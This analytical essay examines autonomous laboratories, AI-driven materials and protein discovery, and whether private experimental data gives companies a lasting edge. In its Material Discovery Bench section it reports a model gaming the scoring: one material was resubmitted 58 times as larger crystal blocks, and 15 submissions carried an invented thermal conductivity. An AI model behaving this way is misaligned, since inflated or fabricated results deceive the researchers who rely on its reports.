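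A model can also learn what it needs from a few experiments of its own. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents run an automated system that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents kept a written hypothesis about how the process worked and revised it after each result. They deliberately tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would succeed. After 18 experiments, they had made highly crystalline films, found that crystallisation began abruptly above a certain temperature, and identified 650 to 690 °C as the best range.

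Those 18 experiments produced new data, and the agents could not have found the range on that equipment without them. But 18 results fit on a page or two, and the agents used them during the work without being retrained. Lithium cobalt oxide is a familiar material and temperature is an easy variable to search, so a less familiar compound with several interacting conditions could need many more runs.

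### What quantum-mechanical calculation can predict

Simulation might supply some of the data that laboratories have not produced. A material's properties follow from the behaviour of its electrons, and quantum mechanics provides the equations for that behaviour. Solving them exactly is impractical for all but tiny systems, because the full description of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates at once. If a computer divides each coordinate into only ten steps, describing ten electrons takes 10³⁰ numbers.

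Density functional theory avoids this by working with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on just three coordinates, so the same grid needs only 1,000 numbers. The theory writes the energy of a material as

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + Exc[n],

where n is the electron density. T is the energy of the electrons' motion, V their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and J the repulsion within the electron cloud as a whole. Exc corrects for the way electrons avoid one another. An exact formula for Exc exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so physicists use approximations.

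A computer can predict a crystal's stiffness and the spacing of its layers by comparing the energies of different arrangements of atoms. The predicted spacing is usually accurate to within a few per cent. A computer can also check whether a crystal is dynamically stable, meaning that atoms nudged out of place are pulled back. Another test compares a compound's energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of competing compounds. If the mixture has less energy, the compound may eventually break down into it.

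The approximations are good enough for many purposes, but their errors matter when two energies are close. Suppose a calculation puts the energy of a new compound 0.02 electronvolts per atom below that of competing materials. Errors of a few hundredths of an electronvolt are common, so the compound's real energy could be higher than theirs. Standard approximations also underestimate band gaps, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. For silicon, they give about 0.6 electronvolts, roughly half the measured value.

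The calculations are least accurate when electrons interact strongly. Standard approximations predict that lanthanum copper oxide is a metal, but it is an insulator. Chemists turn it into a high-temperature superconductor by replacing some of its atoms, so the error occurs in a family of materials close to Periodic's long-term goal. Cubuk's remark that theory and simulation are not enough is more convincing for these materials than for, say, the stiffness of a simple ceramic.

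Most calculations also assume a perfect crystal at absolute zero. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid battery electrolytes, which lithium ions have to move through. A simulation of the ideal crystal may predict that ions pass through it easily. But it leaves out the boundaries between the many small grains of a real sample, which can block the ions, and the unwanted phases that baking the powder may create.

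Even an imperfect simulator can be useful for training models. Bisht and colleagues recommend using simulators to score models' answers during training, and cite work in which training on simulated data improved performance on International Physics Olympiad problems. Unlike Olympiad problems, however, a real furnace may not follow the same physics as the simulator.

### Predicted crystals without recipes

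Google DeepMind's GNoME project, published in 2023 with Cubuk as a co-author, computationally predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. A neural network estimated the stability of possible crystals, density functional theory calculations checked the promising ones, and the network was then retrained on the results.

Materials scientists disagreed about the value of GNoME's proposed materials. Bisht and colleagues report that Cheetham and Seshadri assessed in 2024 whether the proposals were new, whether chemists could make them with current technology and whether they had a practical use, and found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time DeepMind published its predictions.

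The 736 structures are better read as evidence that the method can identify crystals that really exist. They don't imply a success rate of one in 3,000, because nobody had tried to make most of the other structures. The criticism about usefulness is harder to answer. GNoME searched for stability, which a computer can calculate, but a stable crystal may have no interesting properties or no known way to make it. The project had plenty of simulated data, but not the kind a chemist would need to decide what to make and how.

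Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests current AI models on a practical problem from the chip industry. Chipmakers would like to stack memory and logic to save energy, but the insulating materials between the layers conduct heat poorly, so a stacked chip overheats. The models had to find new insulators with a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin and a dielectric constant below 10. The crystals also had to be dynamically stable and reasonably stiff. Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens.

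All seven models found candidates that passed the calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.0 per run, and the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 1.3. Together, the seven models produced more than 500 materials that the company describes as previously unknown. The models also had to write a recipe for making a thin film of each material. A language model graded the recipes using criteria written by thin-film specialists, who also reviewed and calibrated its grading. Only one recipe was plausible enough to try with any real hope of success.

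| Model | Critically flawed | Possible to attempt, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 18% | 1% (one recipe) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The most common fault was that the recipe gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal, and some recipes were dangerous. The gap between finding a candidate and making it was very large, though the percentages may be out of date because developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

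The models also exploited weaknesses in the scoring. In an earlier run, Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same crystal, which the novelty check counted as new. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although its instructions asked for measured values. Cubuk prefers signals from a real laboratory because substitutes for experiments can be exploited in this way.

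The recipes seem to be the best evidence so far for the founders' argument, although their poor quality may be partly due to the candidate materials. Models that could meet four or five calculated targets at once gave almost no useful guidance on how to make the resulting materials, and published papers record synthesis knowledge badly. But the search rewarded calculated properties, and a model can meet those targets with a crystal that no chemist could make. Fable 5's submissions included a series of ultrathin, hydrogen-coated forms of diamond. More synthesis data would not produce a good recipe for a material that cannot be made.

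The published results include no scores for human experts, who might also struggle to write a recipe for a crystal that nobody has made. A fairer test of the models' knowledge would use materials that chemists first made after the models' training ended. If the models wrote good recipes for these, their choice of candidates would be the main problem. If they failed while experts given only each material's name and structure succeeded, the founders' explanation would look much stronger.

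A plausible recipe is also only a starting point, and a laboratory could try some of the weaker ones. Discovered Materials puts the cost of a laboratory run at hundreds of dollars. At $300 a run and the 10 to 30 attempts that Sun's colleagues considered typical for a publishable recipe, trying all 500 candidates would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Periodic and Lila have raised far more than that, but if most of the candidates are impossible to make, most of the money would go to failed attempts.

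### Why models propose similar hypotheses

Discovery also depends on which ideas a model proposes. Bisht and colleagues tested this with 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, using 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them, so similar answers were desirable. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend it. Each model answered ten times per paper.

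To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For new hypotheses about the materials papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Changing to another company's model therefore added only a little variety.

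The researchers also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. On the materials papers, ten answers from one model scored 2.9, and one answer from each of ten models scored 3.6. These scores add little evidence beyond the similarities, since ten answers that all had a similarity of 0.72 to each other would score about 3.1, and ten at 0.64 would score about 3.8.

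The similarity scores are also hard to judge. Every answer in a set concerns the same paper and probably shares its vocabulary, which raises the score regardless of the ideas. Ten human scientists asked to extend one paper might also repeat each other. Without their answers for comparison, the experiment shows that the models' answers resemble one another, but not that the models are less original than people.

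Bisht and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that all the models were trained on the published literature. Work on solid electrolytes, for example, concentrates on a few families of compounds, so a model may keep suggesting those. The other is preference optimisation, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people like. The researchers cite a 2023 study in which it reduced the variety of models' answers, and they consider their own results consistent with this explanation. Their experiment cannot separate the two influences, because models from all four companies share both.

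If the literature is what makes models' suggestions narrow, new experiments in neglected areas should widen the range of ideas. But if the training method is the cause, an autonomous-lab company could add a great deal of laboratory data and still get narrow suggestions, especially if it finishes training with heavy reinforcement learning, which can make a model concentrate on a few successful answers.

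Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that AI agents fail at research because of how they were trained, or at least not because they lack measurements. Trehan and Chopra had AI agents attempt four research projects in machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer, and three failed. The agents kept using popular software and familiar data formats, even when their instructions asked for something else, and they replaced difficult methods with simpler ones when a program ran slowly. New laboratory data would not have helped, because the agents already had the right instructions. However, the models dated from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long programming tasks.

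Bisht and colleagues also cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a result contradicted it in only 26%. An agent that behaves this way will waste new measurements as readily as old ones. The founders can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning on real outcomes could teach a model to pay attention to those outcomes. That would be an argument for using the laboratory to provide training rewards rather than text.

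To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an open model with versions released from before and after preference optimisation. If the earlier version proposed a much wider range of sound hypotheses for the same papers, the training method would be the main cause. If both versions were equally narrow, researchers could train the earlier one further on laboratory records, repeat the later stages and see whether the range grew. Records from a single company, though, would probably steer the model towards materials that company already makes.

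## Reports from automated laboratories in operation

Several automated laboratories have now run long enough to show what they can produce and which jobs people still do. The most detailed account of a language model choosing the experiments comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that lets scientists use its robotic laboratory remotely. In six months they tested more than 36,000 mixtures, trying to make one protein more cheaply.

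In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to search for the mixture of ingredients with the lowest cost per gram of protein in cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins outside living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, keep the fluid that contains the protein-making machinery (the lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy. These ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

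### One plate through the loop

GPT-5 began by designing plates, which are plastic trays with 384 tiny wells. Each plate had room for 78 mixtures, each repeated in four wells so that the scientists could see how much the results varied. The other 72 wells held controls and known amounts of the protein. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. Some designs failed this check, so the team requested twice as many as it needed.

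Serious mistakes still got through in 2 of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed. On one, the model changed the fixed amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded the 20 microlitres allowed. On the other, a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in each well, so no protein formed.

Robots carried each plate between machines that dispensed the ingredients, the DNA and the lysate. GPT-5's notes from the first round described a problem with repeats of the same mixture, which varied by more than 40%. Some stock solutions were too concentrated to dispense accurately, and others formed solids. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

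Plates then usually spent 20 hours at 30 °C, though some waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount in each well by its brightness. Few experiments have results this easy to measure. But the small wells let in less oxygen than the 2-millilitre tubes used for the final comparison, and mixtures behaved differently in the two.

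| Recipe | Cost per gram, tubes | Yield, tubes (grams per litre) | Yield, 384-well plates (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | $698 | 2.39 | About 0.25 |
| GPT-5's cheapest | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5's most consistent | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |

The recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest plate yield of the six finalists, so a search that relied on plates alone would have ranked it last among them. The plate tests were a quick substitute for the tube tests the team cared about, which people had to run by hand.

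GPT-5 interpreted the results between rounds. For example, it found that mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre in the last round, compared with 0.131 for mixtures without it. This does not prove that spermidine helps, because GPT-5 chose which mixtures received it and may have added it mostly to those that were already better. Testing the same mixtures with and without spermidine would show whether it helps, and Smith and colleagues say that GPT-5's explanations still need such experiments.

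For the following rounds, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients. Staff bought the ones they could find, but most of the proposed enzymes were not on sale. The team also had another language model, in the role of a senior scientist, score the designs before choosing which to run. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, so the scores were little help in deciding what to try next.

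### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

The cost of the protein fell 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The old recipe cost about $1,676 a litre and yielded about 2.4 grams. The new mixture yields 3.04 grams a litre, so at $422 a gram it must cost about $1,283 a litre. A litre therefore became 23% cheaper and yielded 27% more protein.

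Roughly four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. The workflow fixed the amounts of both for all the reactions, so GPT-5 did not choose them, but it found mixtures that yielded well with less of each. It also more than halved the cost of the other ingredients per gram of protein.

The largest improvement came in the fourth round, but so much had changed at once that no one can say which change mattered most. Staff had just improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA template. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, fuller records of each run and the paper describing the previous best recipe. The published 27% gain is measured against the yield reported in that paper. Testing the old recipe with Ginkgo's new lysate and DNA would show how much of the gain came from the new recipe.

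Some of GPT-5's useful ideas also came from its training. Before it was given the earlier paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made the previous record possible, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. That paper had appeared as a preprint less than a week before GPT-5's release, so the model had almost certainly not trained on it. This is evidence against the strong version of the founders' argument, at least for proposing ingredients. Finding the right amounts still required measurements. Smith and colleagues think they collected enough data to support reinforcement learning, but in the loop they describe, the data were used to choose the next experiments.

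People wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work covered one protein in one system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared on a standard gel, though a more sensitive test detected nine. The result is a real but narrow improvement to a manufacturing recipe.

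### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory jointly run the A-Lab, where robots bake mixed powders. A person or a program then has to work out from an X-ray pattern what the furnace produced, which is less direct than converting brightness into an amount of protein. In November 2023, the A-Lab team, which included Periodic's Cubuk, reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new compounds in 17 days.

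Other chemists doubted that the compounds were new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. Two metals might alternate in a regular pattern in an ordered crystal but occupy the same positions at random in a disordered one. The X-ray patterns can look very similar, because ordering may add only a few weak peaks. Software that tests only the ordered structure can therefore fit the pattern well and still be wrong. Leeman and colleagues suggest that the error may have begun with the predictions, since disorder takes a lot of computation to model.

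The A-Lab team then checked the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 reported successes and say X-ray diffraction alone is inconclusive for the other four. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets and dates the correction to 2026.

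A success rate of 63% is impressive for machines working through unfamiliar recipes, but the campaign is no longer good evidence of discovery. The dispute over what the robots made in 17 days of experiments lasted more than two years, and the two assessments are still hard to reconcile unless a disordered version of a target counts as the target.

### A thousand pairs of powders

The laboratory's later work was more cautious about identification. In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) tested every pair of 46 common starting powders, a total of 1,035 reactions. Someone had to choose the powders, and the temperatures followed a simple rule, so this was a planned survey in which software did not choose the next experiment.

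For each reaction, a machine weighed two powders into a vial containing small ceramic balls and added ethanol, and a mixer blended the powders and ethanol into a slurry. Robots dried the slurry in a crucible, heated it to the chosen temperature, held it there for an hour and let it cool. They shook the crucible with another ball inside to loosen the product, then sieved the powder and pressed some of it onto a disc for an eight-minute X-ray scan. Thirty-five samples gave no powder that the instruments could analyse. Some had come out of the furnace as a liquid or a clay-like lump, which the robots could not handle.

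The project produced 1,351 scans, which took about 180 hours to record. Software proposed which substances were present, and researchers checked the results, ordered new scans where the signal was too weak and redid the analysis by hand where the software was wrong. Two experts then independently graded the fit for each scan, and a third decided when they disagreed. At only four minutes per grade, the first two grades would have taken a combined 180 hours or so, about as long as recording the scans.

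Chemists often use Tammann's rule to estimate the temperature at which two powders begin to react. The rule puts it at two-thirds of the lower melting point, and the team set the furnace to that temperature, rounded down to the nearest 100 °C. Only 25.3% of the 1,000 usable samples contained a product made from both powders. In 36.7%, neither powder had changed, and in the other 38%, one or both had changed without combining. Longer heating might have produced more reactions, but the published literature lacks records of failures like these 747.

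Failed experiments are useful because they set a lower limit on the temperature at which a reaction begins, while published successes mostly provide upper limits. If two powders react at 900 °C, for example, their reaction begins at or below 900 °C. If an hour at 500 °C produces no reaction, it begins above 500 °C, at least for that heating time.

In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) combined the 1,000 results with 866 from published papers and trained a model with only three inputs. On 26 reactions whose starting temperatures were known from other measurements, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. Adding 29 more inputs, which a language model had helped devise, did not improve the model.

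The model explained only about 30% of the variation between the 26 reactions, so a chemist would still need to try several temperatures. The study also lacks a version of the model trained on the published results alone, so it doesn't show how much the new experiments contributed. Walters and colleagues expect predictions to improve as more such data accumulate. That is plausible, but the failure of the 29 extra inputs doesn't show whether the model needs more reactions or a better account of the chemistry.

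The dataset, which a public laboratory produced, is also free for anyone to download and use. It has much of what the founders say AI needs, including failures, temperature logs and raw measurements.

### Breakdowns and the people on call

Scientists still have to step in when something goes wrong in an automated lab. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (June 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out. The work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

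According to the magazine, the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still set the direction and decide what to test next. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week in Salt Lake City. Each experiment is one well of cells that a microscope photographs, and 2.2 million wells fit on about 1,400 plates. Experiment counts are therefore a poor way to compare the output of a laboratory that photographs cells with that of one that bakes ceramics.

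Costs are just as hard to compare. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo, which sells this equipment, expects automation to change research spending from 95% overhead to 90% reagents and to provide ten times as much data per dollar. Scientific American reports that a US national laboratory opened a $47 million Ginkgo system in December 2025. Spread over ten years, that is almost $13,000 a day before reagents. The system has to be busy most of the time to justify its price, and a breakdown at night wastes money as well as samples.

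### Building a laboratory for each new experiment

A robotic laboratory can usually run only the kinds of procedure its engineers have prepared it for. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols for GPT-5, and someone would have to write new ones for a different experiment. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to give this work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The agents first built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, from photographs and equipment manuals. They planned the robots' movements in the simulation, tried them on the real machines and saved the successful ones as programs. In one demonstration, the system prepared 96 wells of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, and a robotic arm then moved, sealed and loaded the plate in 19 stages. A person supplied the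 initial information and approved the plan.

The chemistry was already familiar, so the achievement was connecting the machines. Long sequences like this need very reliable steps. If each of the 255 commands and stages independently had a 99.9% chance of working, the whole run would succeed 77% of the time, compared with 8% if each had a 99% chance.

Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell that anything was wrong. Cameras were not accurate enough to guide a plate into a tight holder, and the arm managed it only with force sensors. The agents' reasoning was also too slow to control a chemical procedure as it ran, so the team turned the agents' successful movements into fixed programs. Sometimes the agents got stuck in disagreements until a person stepped in. On another platform, an operator had to help determine how far to lower a needle because the camera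 images did not show it.

Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves, and they demonstrated transport between separate workstations only in simulation. But the agents did some work that usually needs a specialist. On a machine for light-driven chemistry, they modelled 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. In later tests, the model predicted the liquid's arrival time to within 1.4 seconds over journeys of 5 to 10 minutes. If skills like these carry over to other laboratories, the cost of setting up a new kind of experiment could fall substantially.

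General scientific knowledge may not be enough for such work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent at its laboratory work. Laboratory data could help, but useful records would have to cover physical problems, such as jammed drawers and misplaced needles, as much as chemistry.

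### Lila's reported discoveries

Lila has described several results that sound more like discoveries, but has released few measurements to support them. According to the notes to its executives' interview with Latent Space, the company has made catalysts that speed up electrochemical reactions without platinum or related metals. Lila's model first suggested ordinary compositions, then one that an experienced specialist called stupid, and eventually the best performers the company had made. This could be important because platinum-group metals are expensive. However, the notes don't give the catalysts' activity or how long they last, and Lila's best catalysts may not outperform the best ones made elsewhere.

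Lila also says it redesigned a test of how much gas a porous material absorbs, making it about 2,500 times faster. At that speed, a test that had taken a day would take 35 seconds. Chemists could then screen far more materials for capturing carbon dioxide, provided the fast test's results agree with the slow one's. The notes include no comparison of their accuracy.

The most ambitious claim concerns CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that alters a patient's immune cells to attack a tumour. Doctors usually take the cells out, modify them and put them back, but Lila is working on a version that alters them inside the body. The company says it had data from non-human primates within six months, at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort in the field. Scientific American notes that this claim comes from a company case study and that nobody has independently confirmed it. For comparison, Latent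 Space cites the $2.1 billion that the drug company AbbVie paid for Capstan, another developer of such treatments, but that price also reflects hopes of future profit and doesn't show what the research cost.

These claims may well be true, and companies often hold back details while they apply for patents. But the claims don't show that Lila's data produced the results, which might also have come from faster equipment, good scientists or a strong general-purpose model. Beam told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited", and that brute force leads only to a slightly better drug. That is an odd position for a company that advertises its trillions of tokens, unless the data is mainly meant to make the model more intelligent.

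### More data than the staff could interpret

Beam's remark fits Periodic's early experience, when the company had more data than its scientists could make sense of. Periodic had not expected this, according to 机器之心, and Fedus called it an intelligence bottleneck.

The admission deserves more weight than most of the founders' claims because it runs against their commercial interest in presenting data as the scarce resource. It is also consistent with the A-Lab's experience. If a laboratory makes 100 complicated samples a day and an expert needs two hours to interpret each one, a day's samples take 200 hours to analyze, or 25 experts working eight-hour days. Doubling the number of furnaces without adding experts would only increase the backlog.

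X-ray patterns must be interpreted before they can be used as training data, so a shortage of analysis also limits the supply. If a program labels the patterns and nobody checks the labels, mistakes like those in the A-Lab's 2023 results can enter the training set.

The founders can reply that Periodic dealt with the problem by training Neon to read the patterns, partly with data from its own laboratory. That is a good use for the data, though general-purpose models with the same tools could already read many of the patterns. The Ginkgo experiments avoided the problem because the protein's glow needed little interpretation. A company that wants to automate materials research may therefore gain more at first from better analysis, or from measurements that are easier to read, than from more experiments.

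## Evidence on whether the data must be private

Drug companies have kept most of their experimental data secret for decades, so their experience is the best evidence on the founders' claim that owning data brings a lasting advantage. The claim conflates whether models improve when trained on data now held in company archives with whether a company gains more by withholding that data than by sharing it. For example, an archive of failed drug candidates might improve any model trained on it, including a competitor's.

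### How ten drug companies trained a model together

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained models jointly in a project called MELLODDY without showing one another their data. The European Union and the companies gave it €18 million, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The models learned to use a molecule's structure to predict its results in standard laboratory tests, such as whether it blocks a certain protein.

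The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. Most came from quick tests at a single concentration. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 100 million came from more informative tests, which measure a molecule at several concentrations. The companies had still tested only a tiny fraction of the possible molecule-assay pairs.

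The method is called federated learning. Each company kept a copy of a neural network with two parts. The trunk, identical at all ten companies, turned a molecule's structure into a list of numbers. The head, which never left its owner, turned that list into predictions for the owner's assays. In each round, every company ran some of its data through the network and calculated a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. A central server added up the ten gradients for the trunk, and all ten companies made the same update:

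new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀),

where g₁ to g₁₀ are the companies' gradients and η sets the size of the step.

Each company keeps its data private, but the gradients it shares can still reveal information about them. Someone who sees one company's gradient can tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company trained on a particular molecule, and so learn what a rival is working on. The companies therefore disguised their gradients with random numbers that cancel out when the gradients are added together. If one company sends g₁ + r and another sends g₂ − r, the sum is still g₁ + g₂, but neither message alone reveals a gradient. A member could still discover that some company had used a molecule, but not which one, provided that all ten took part in every round.

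All ten companies got better models, though not by much. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint models were typically 4% better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% better at estimating how active they were. These percentages are shares of the distance to a perfect model:

gain = (joint score − own score) / (1 − own score).

The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' own scores for sorting molecules as 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.70 would have reached about 0.712.

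The joint models could also make confident predictions about a wider range of molecules. But according to *Paper comment* (2023), a review by a chemist who had joined some of the project's early discussions, most of the additional predictions were that a molecule would be inactive, which can save a chemist some tests but doesn't find a drug. The gains were markedly larger for assays of safety and of how the body absorbs and clears a drug, perhaps because every company needs this information whatever disease it works on.

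The shared trunk learned from roughly ten times as many molecules as an average member had, but the main gain was only 4% of the gap to a perfect score. If the gap shrinks according to Cubuk's power law, the exponent b is about 0.018, and halving the gap would take around 10¹⁷ times as much data. This calculation is not a forecast, because each company could benefit from the others' results only through the trunk, and the network was simple by today's standards. But the companies seldom shared assay protocols, and a tenfold increase in data from other companies' tests evidently adds little to a company's model of its own tests.

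The benefit was also uneven, and companies that contributed little data gained more. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." This supports the founders' argument in one respect, because the owner of the largest archive has the least reason to join and would mostly be helping its competitors. It also suggests that the last few million molecules in a large archive are worth less than the first few million.

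### Protein structures from five companies

A later project, the AI Structural Biology Network, had a much larger effect. In it, nine drug companies improve protein-structure models by federated training, using software from the Berlin company Apheris. The project started from a gap in the public Protein Data Bank. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more such structures in their own archives, because their chemists routinely measure how a drug candidate fits into its target protein.

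AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used 20,167 such structures to train OpenFold3, an open model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. Their data roughly tripled the number of drug-related structures available for training. The companies first had to agree on a file format, quality thresholds, and a way to keep one company's test cases out of another's training set. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a run of about a month on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, 16 per company. Every few minutes each company sent an update of about two gigabytes, and all five waited for the slowest.

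The companies tested the model on 1,056 held-out private structures. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of small molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Apheris says the model beat the best public model by about 10 percentage points, so switching to that public model would have provided about 8 of the 18 points without any private structures. All the figures come from Apheris, the organiser. The test structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so the gain may be smaller for molecules from outside those companies.

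The 10 points are 16% of the gap between the best public model and a perfect one, four times MELLODDY's 4%. The difference is partly due to the baseline, because MELLODDY compared its joint models with ones that each company had trained on its own archive. The kind of data probably matters too, because a structure records the positions of atoms, which mean the same thing in every laboratory, while two assays of the same protein may use different cells, doses and cut-offs.

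This result is the clearest evidence so far that private data can improve a model. It is also evidence for companies training a model jointly rather than alone, because the joint model beat every model trained on only one company's structures. Apheris' overview doesn't give the margin, which a company would want to know before deciding whether to join.

But the companies have not made the model public, so it is private to a group of companies instead of a single one. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the project would improve the public version of OpenFold3, whereas Apheris states that the weights belong to the participating members. Four companies have already begun a second project, on how tightly molecules bind.

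Eli Lilly also uses its private archive to get data from other companies. Through its TuneLab platform, it lets smaller companies use models trained on its data, and they let Lilly train the models on theirs. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. This may be the best case for a lasting advantage from private data, since the first archive attracts more data that the owner did not have to produce. But the owner has to let others use its models.

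### Recursion's images and its drugs

Recursion, founded in Utah in 2013, is the longest-running company built on its own experimental images. Its robots switch off genes in human cells or treat the cells with drugs, then stain and photograph them. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. Two treatments that produce similar lists may act on the same process in the cell, and a drug that makes diseased cells look healthy again may be worth developing.

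By 2024 Recursion said it held more than 50 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That year its researchers reported training networks on up to 93 million images by having them fill in hidden parts of each one. The best network was up to 11.5% better at recovering known biological relationships than the type Recursion had used before. The two differed in training method as well as scale, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra images contributed. It also measured agreement with public databases, whereas Recursion hopes to find what those databases lack.

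Recursion's drugs have had mixed results. Its best-known candidate, REC-994, was an existing compound that it tested against a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Patients tolerated it and early scans suggested a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped it in May 2025 along with two other programmes. REC-4881, which came from Takeda, looked more promising. In a small trial without a placebo group, it reduced polyps in patients with an inherited bowel disease by a median of 43%.

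Neither result is strong evidence about the value of the images. Other people had designed both molecules, and the company chose them years before it built its largest models. It gained more of its drugs by merging with Exscientia, another AI drug company, in 2024. A trial can also fail because the dose is wrong or the disease progresses too slowly to measure.

Chance also makes it hard to tell from clinical trials whether Recursion's data helps. About 90% of the drugs that reach trials fail, according to Oldenhof and colleagues. If the data doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, it would take about 85 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company of Recursion's size will test that many soon. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, told Amsen that getting from a target to a medicine takes 10 to 20 years, and that AI might shorten the first year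 to six months.

So Recursion's record shows that a very large private archive can exist for a decade without producing an approved drug, but it doesn't refute the founders' argument. *AI制药狂奔之后，突然踩下刹车* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese trade article, predicts that AI will help drug companies mainly by letting them run more programmes for the same money, with little change in the share that succeed.

### Public alternatives

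Some of the people who built the private projects now prefer public ones. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the data's lack of diversity. Companies have mostly tested molecules relevant to well-known diseases, and combining their archives doesn't fill the gaps. Engkvist suggested that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, whose members jointly generate and publish data on how proteins interact with small molecules.

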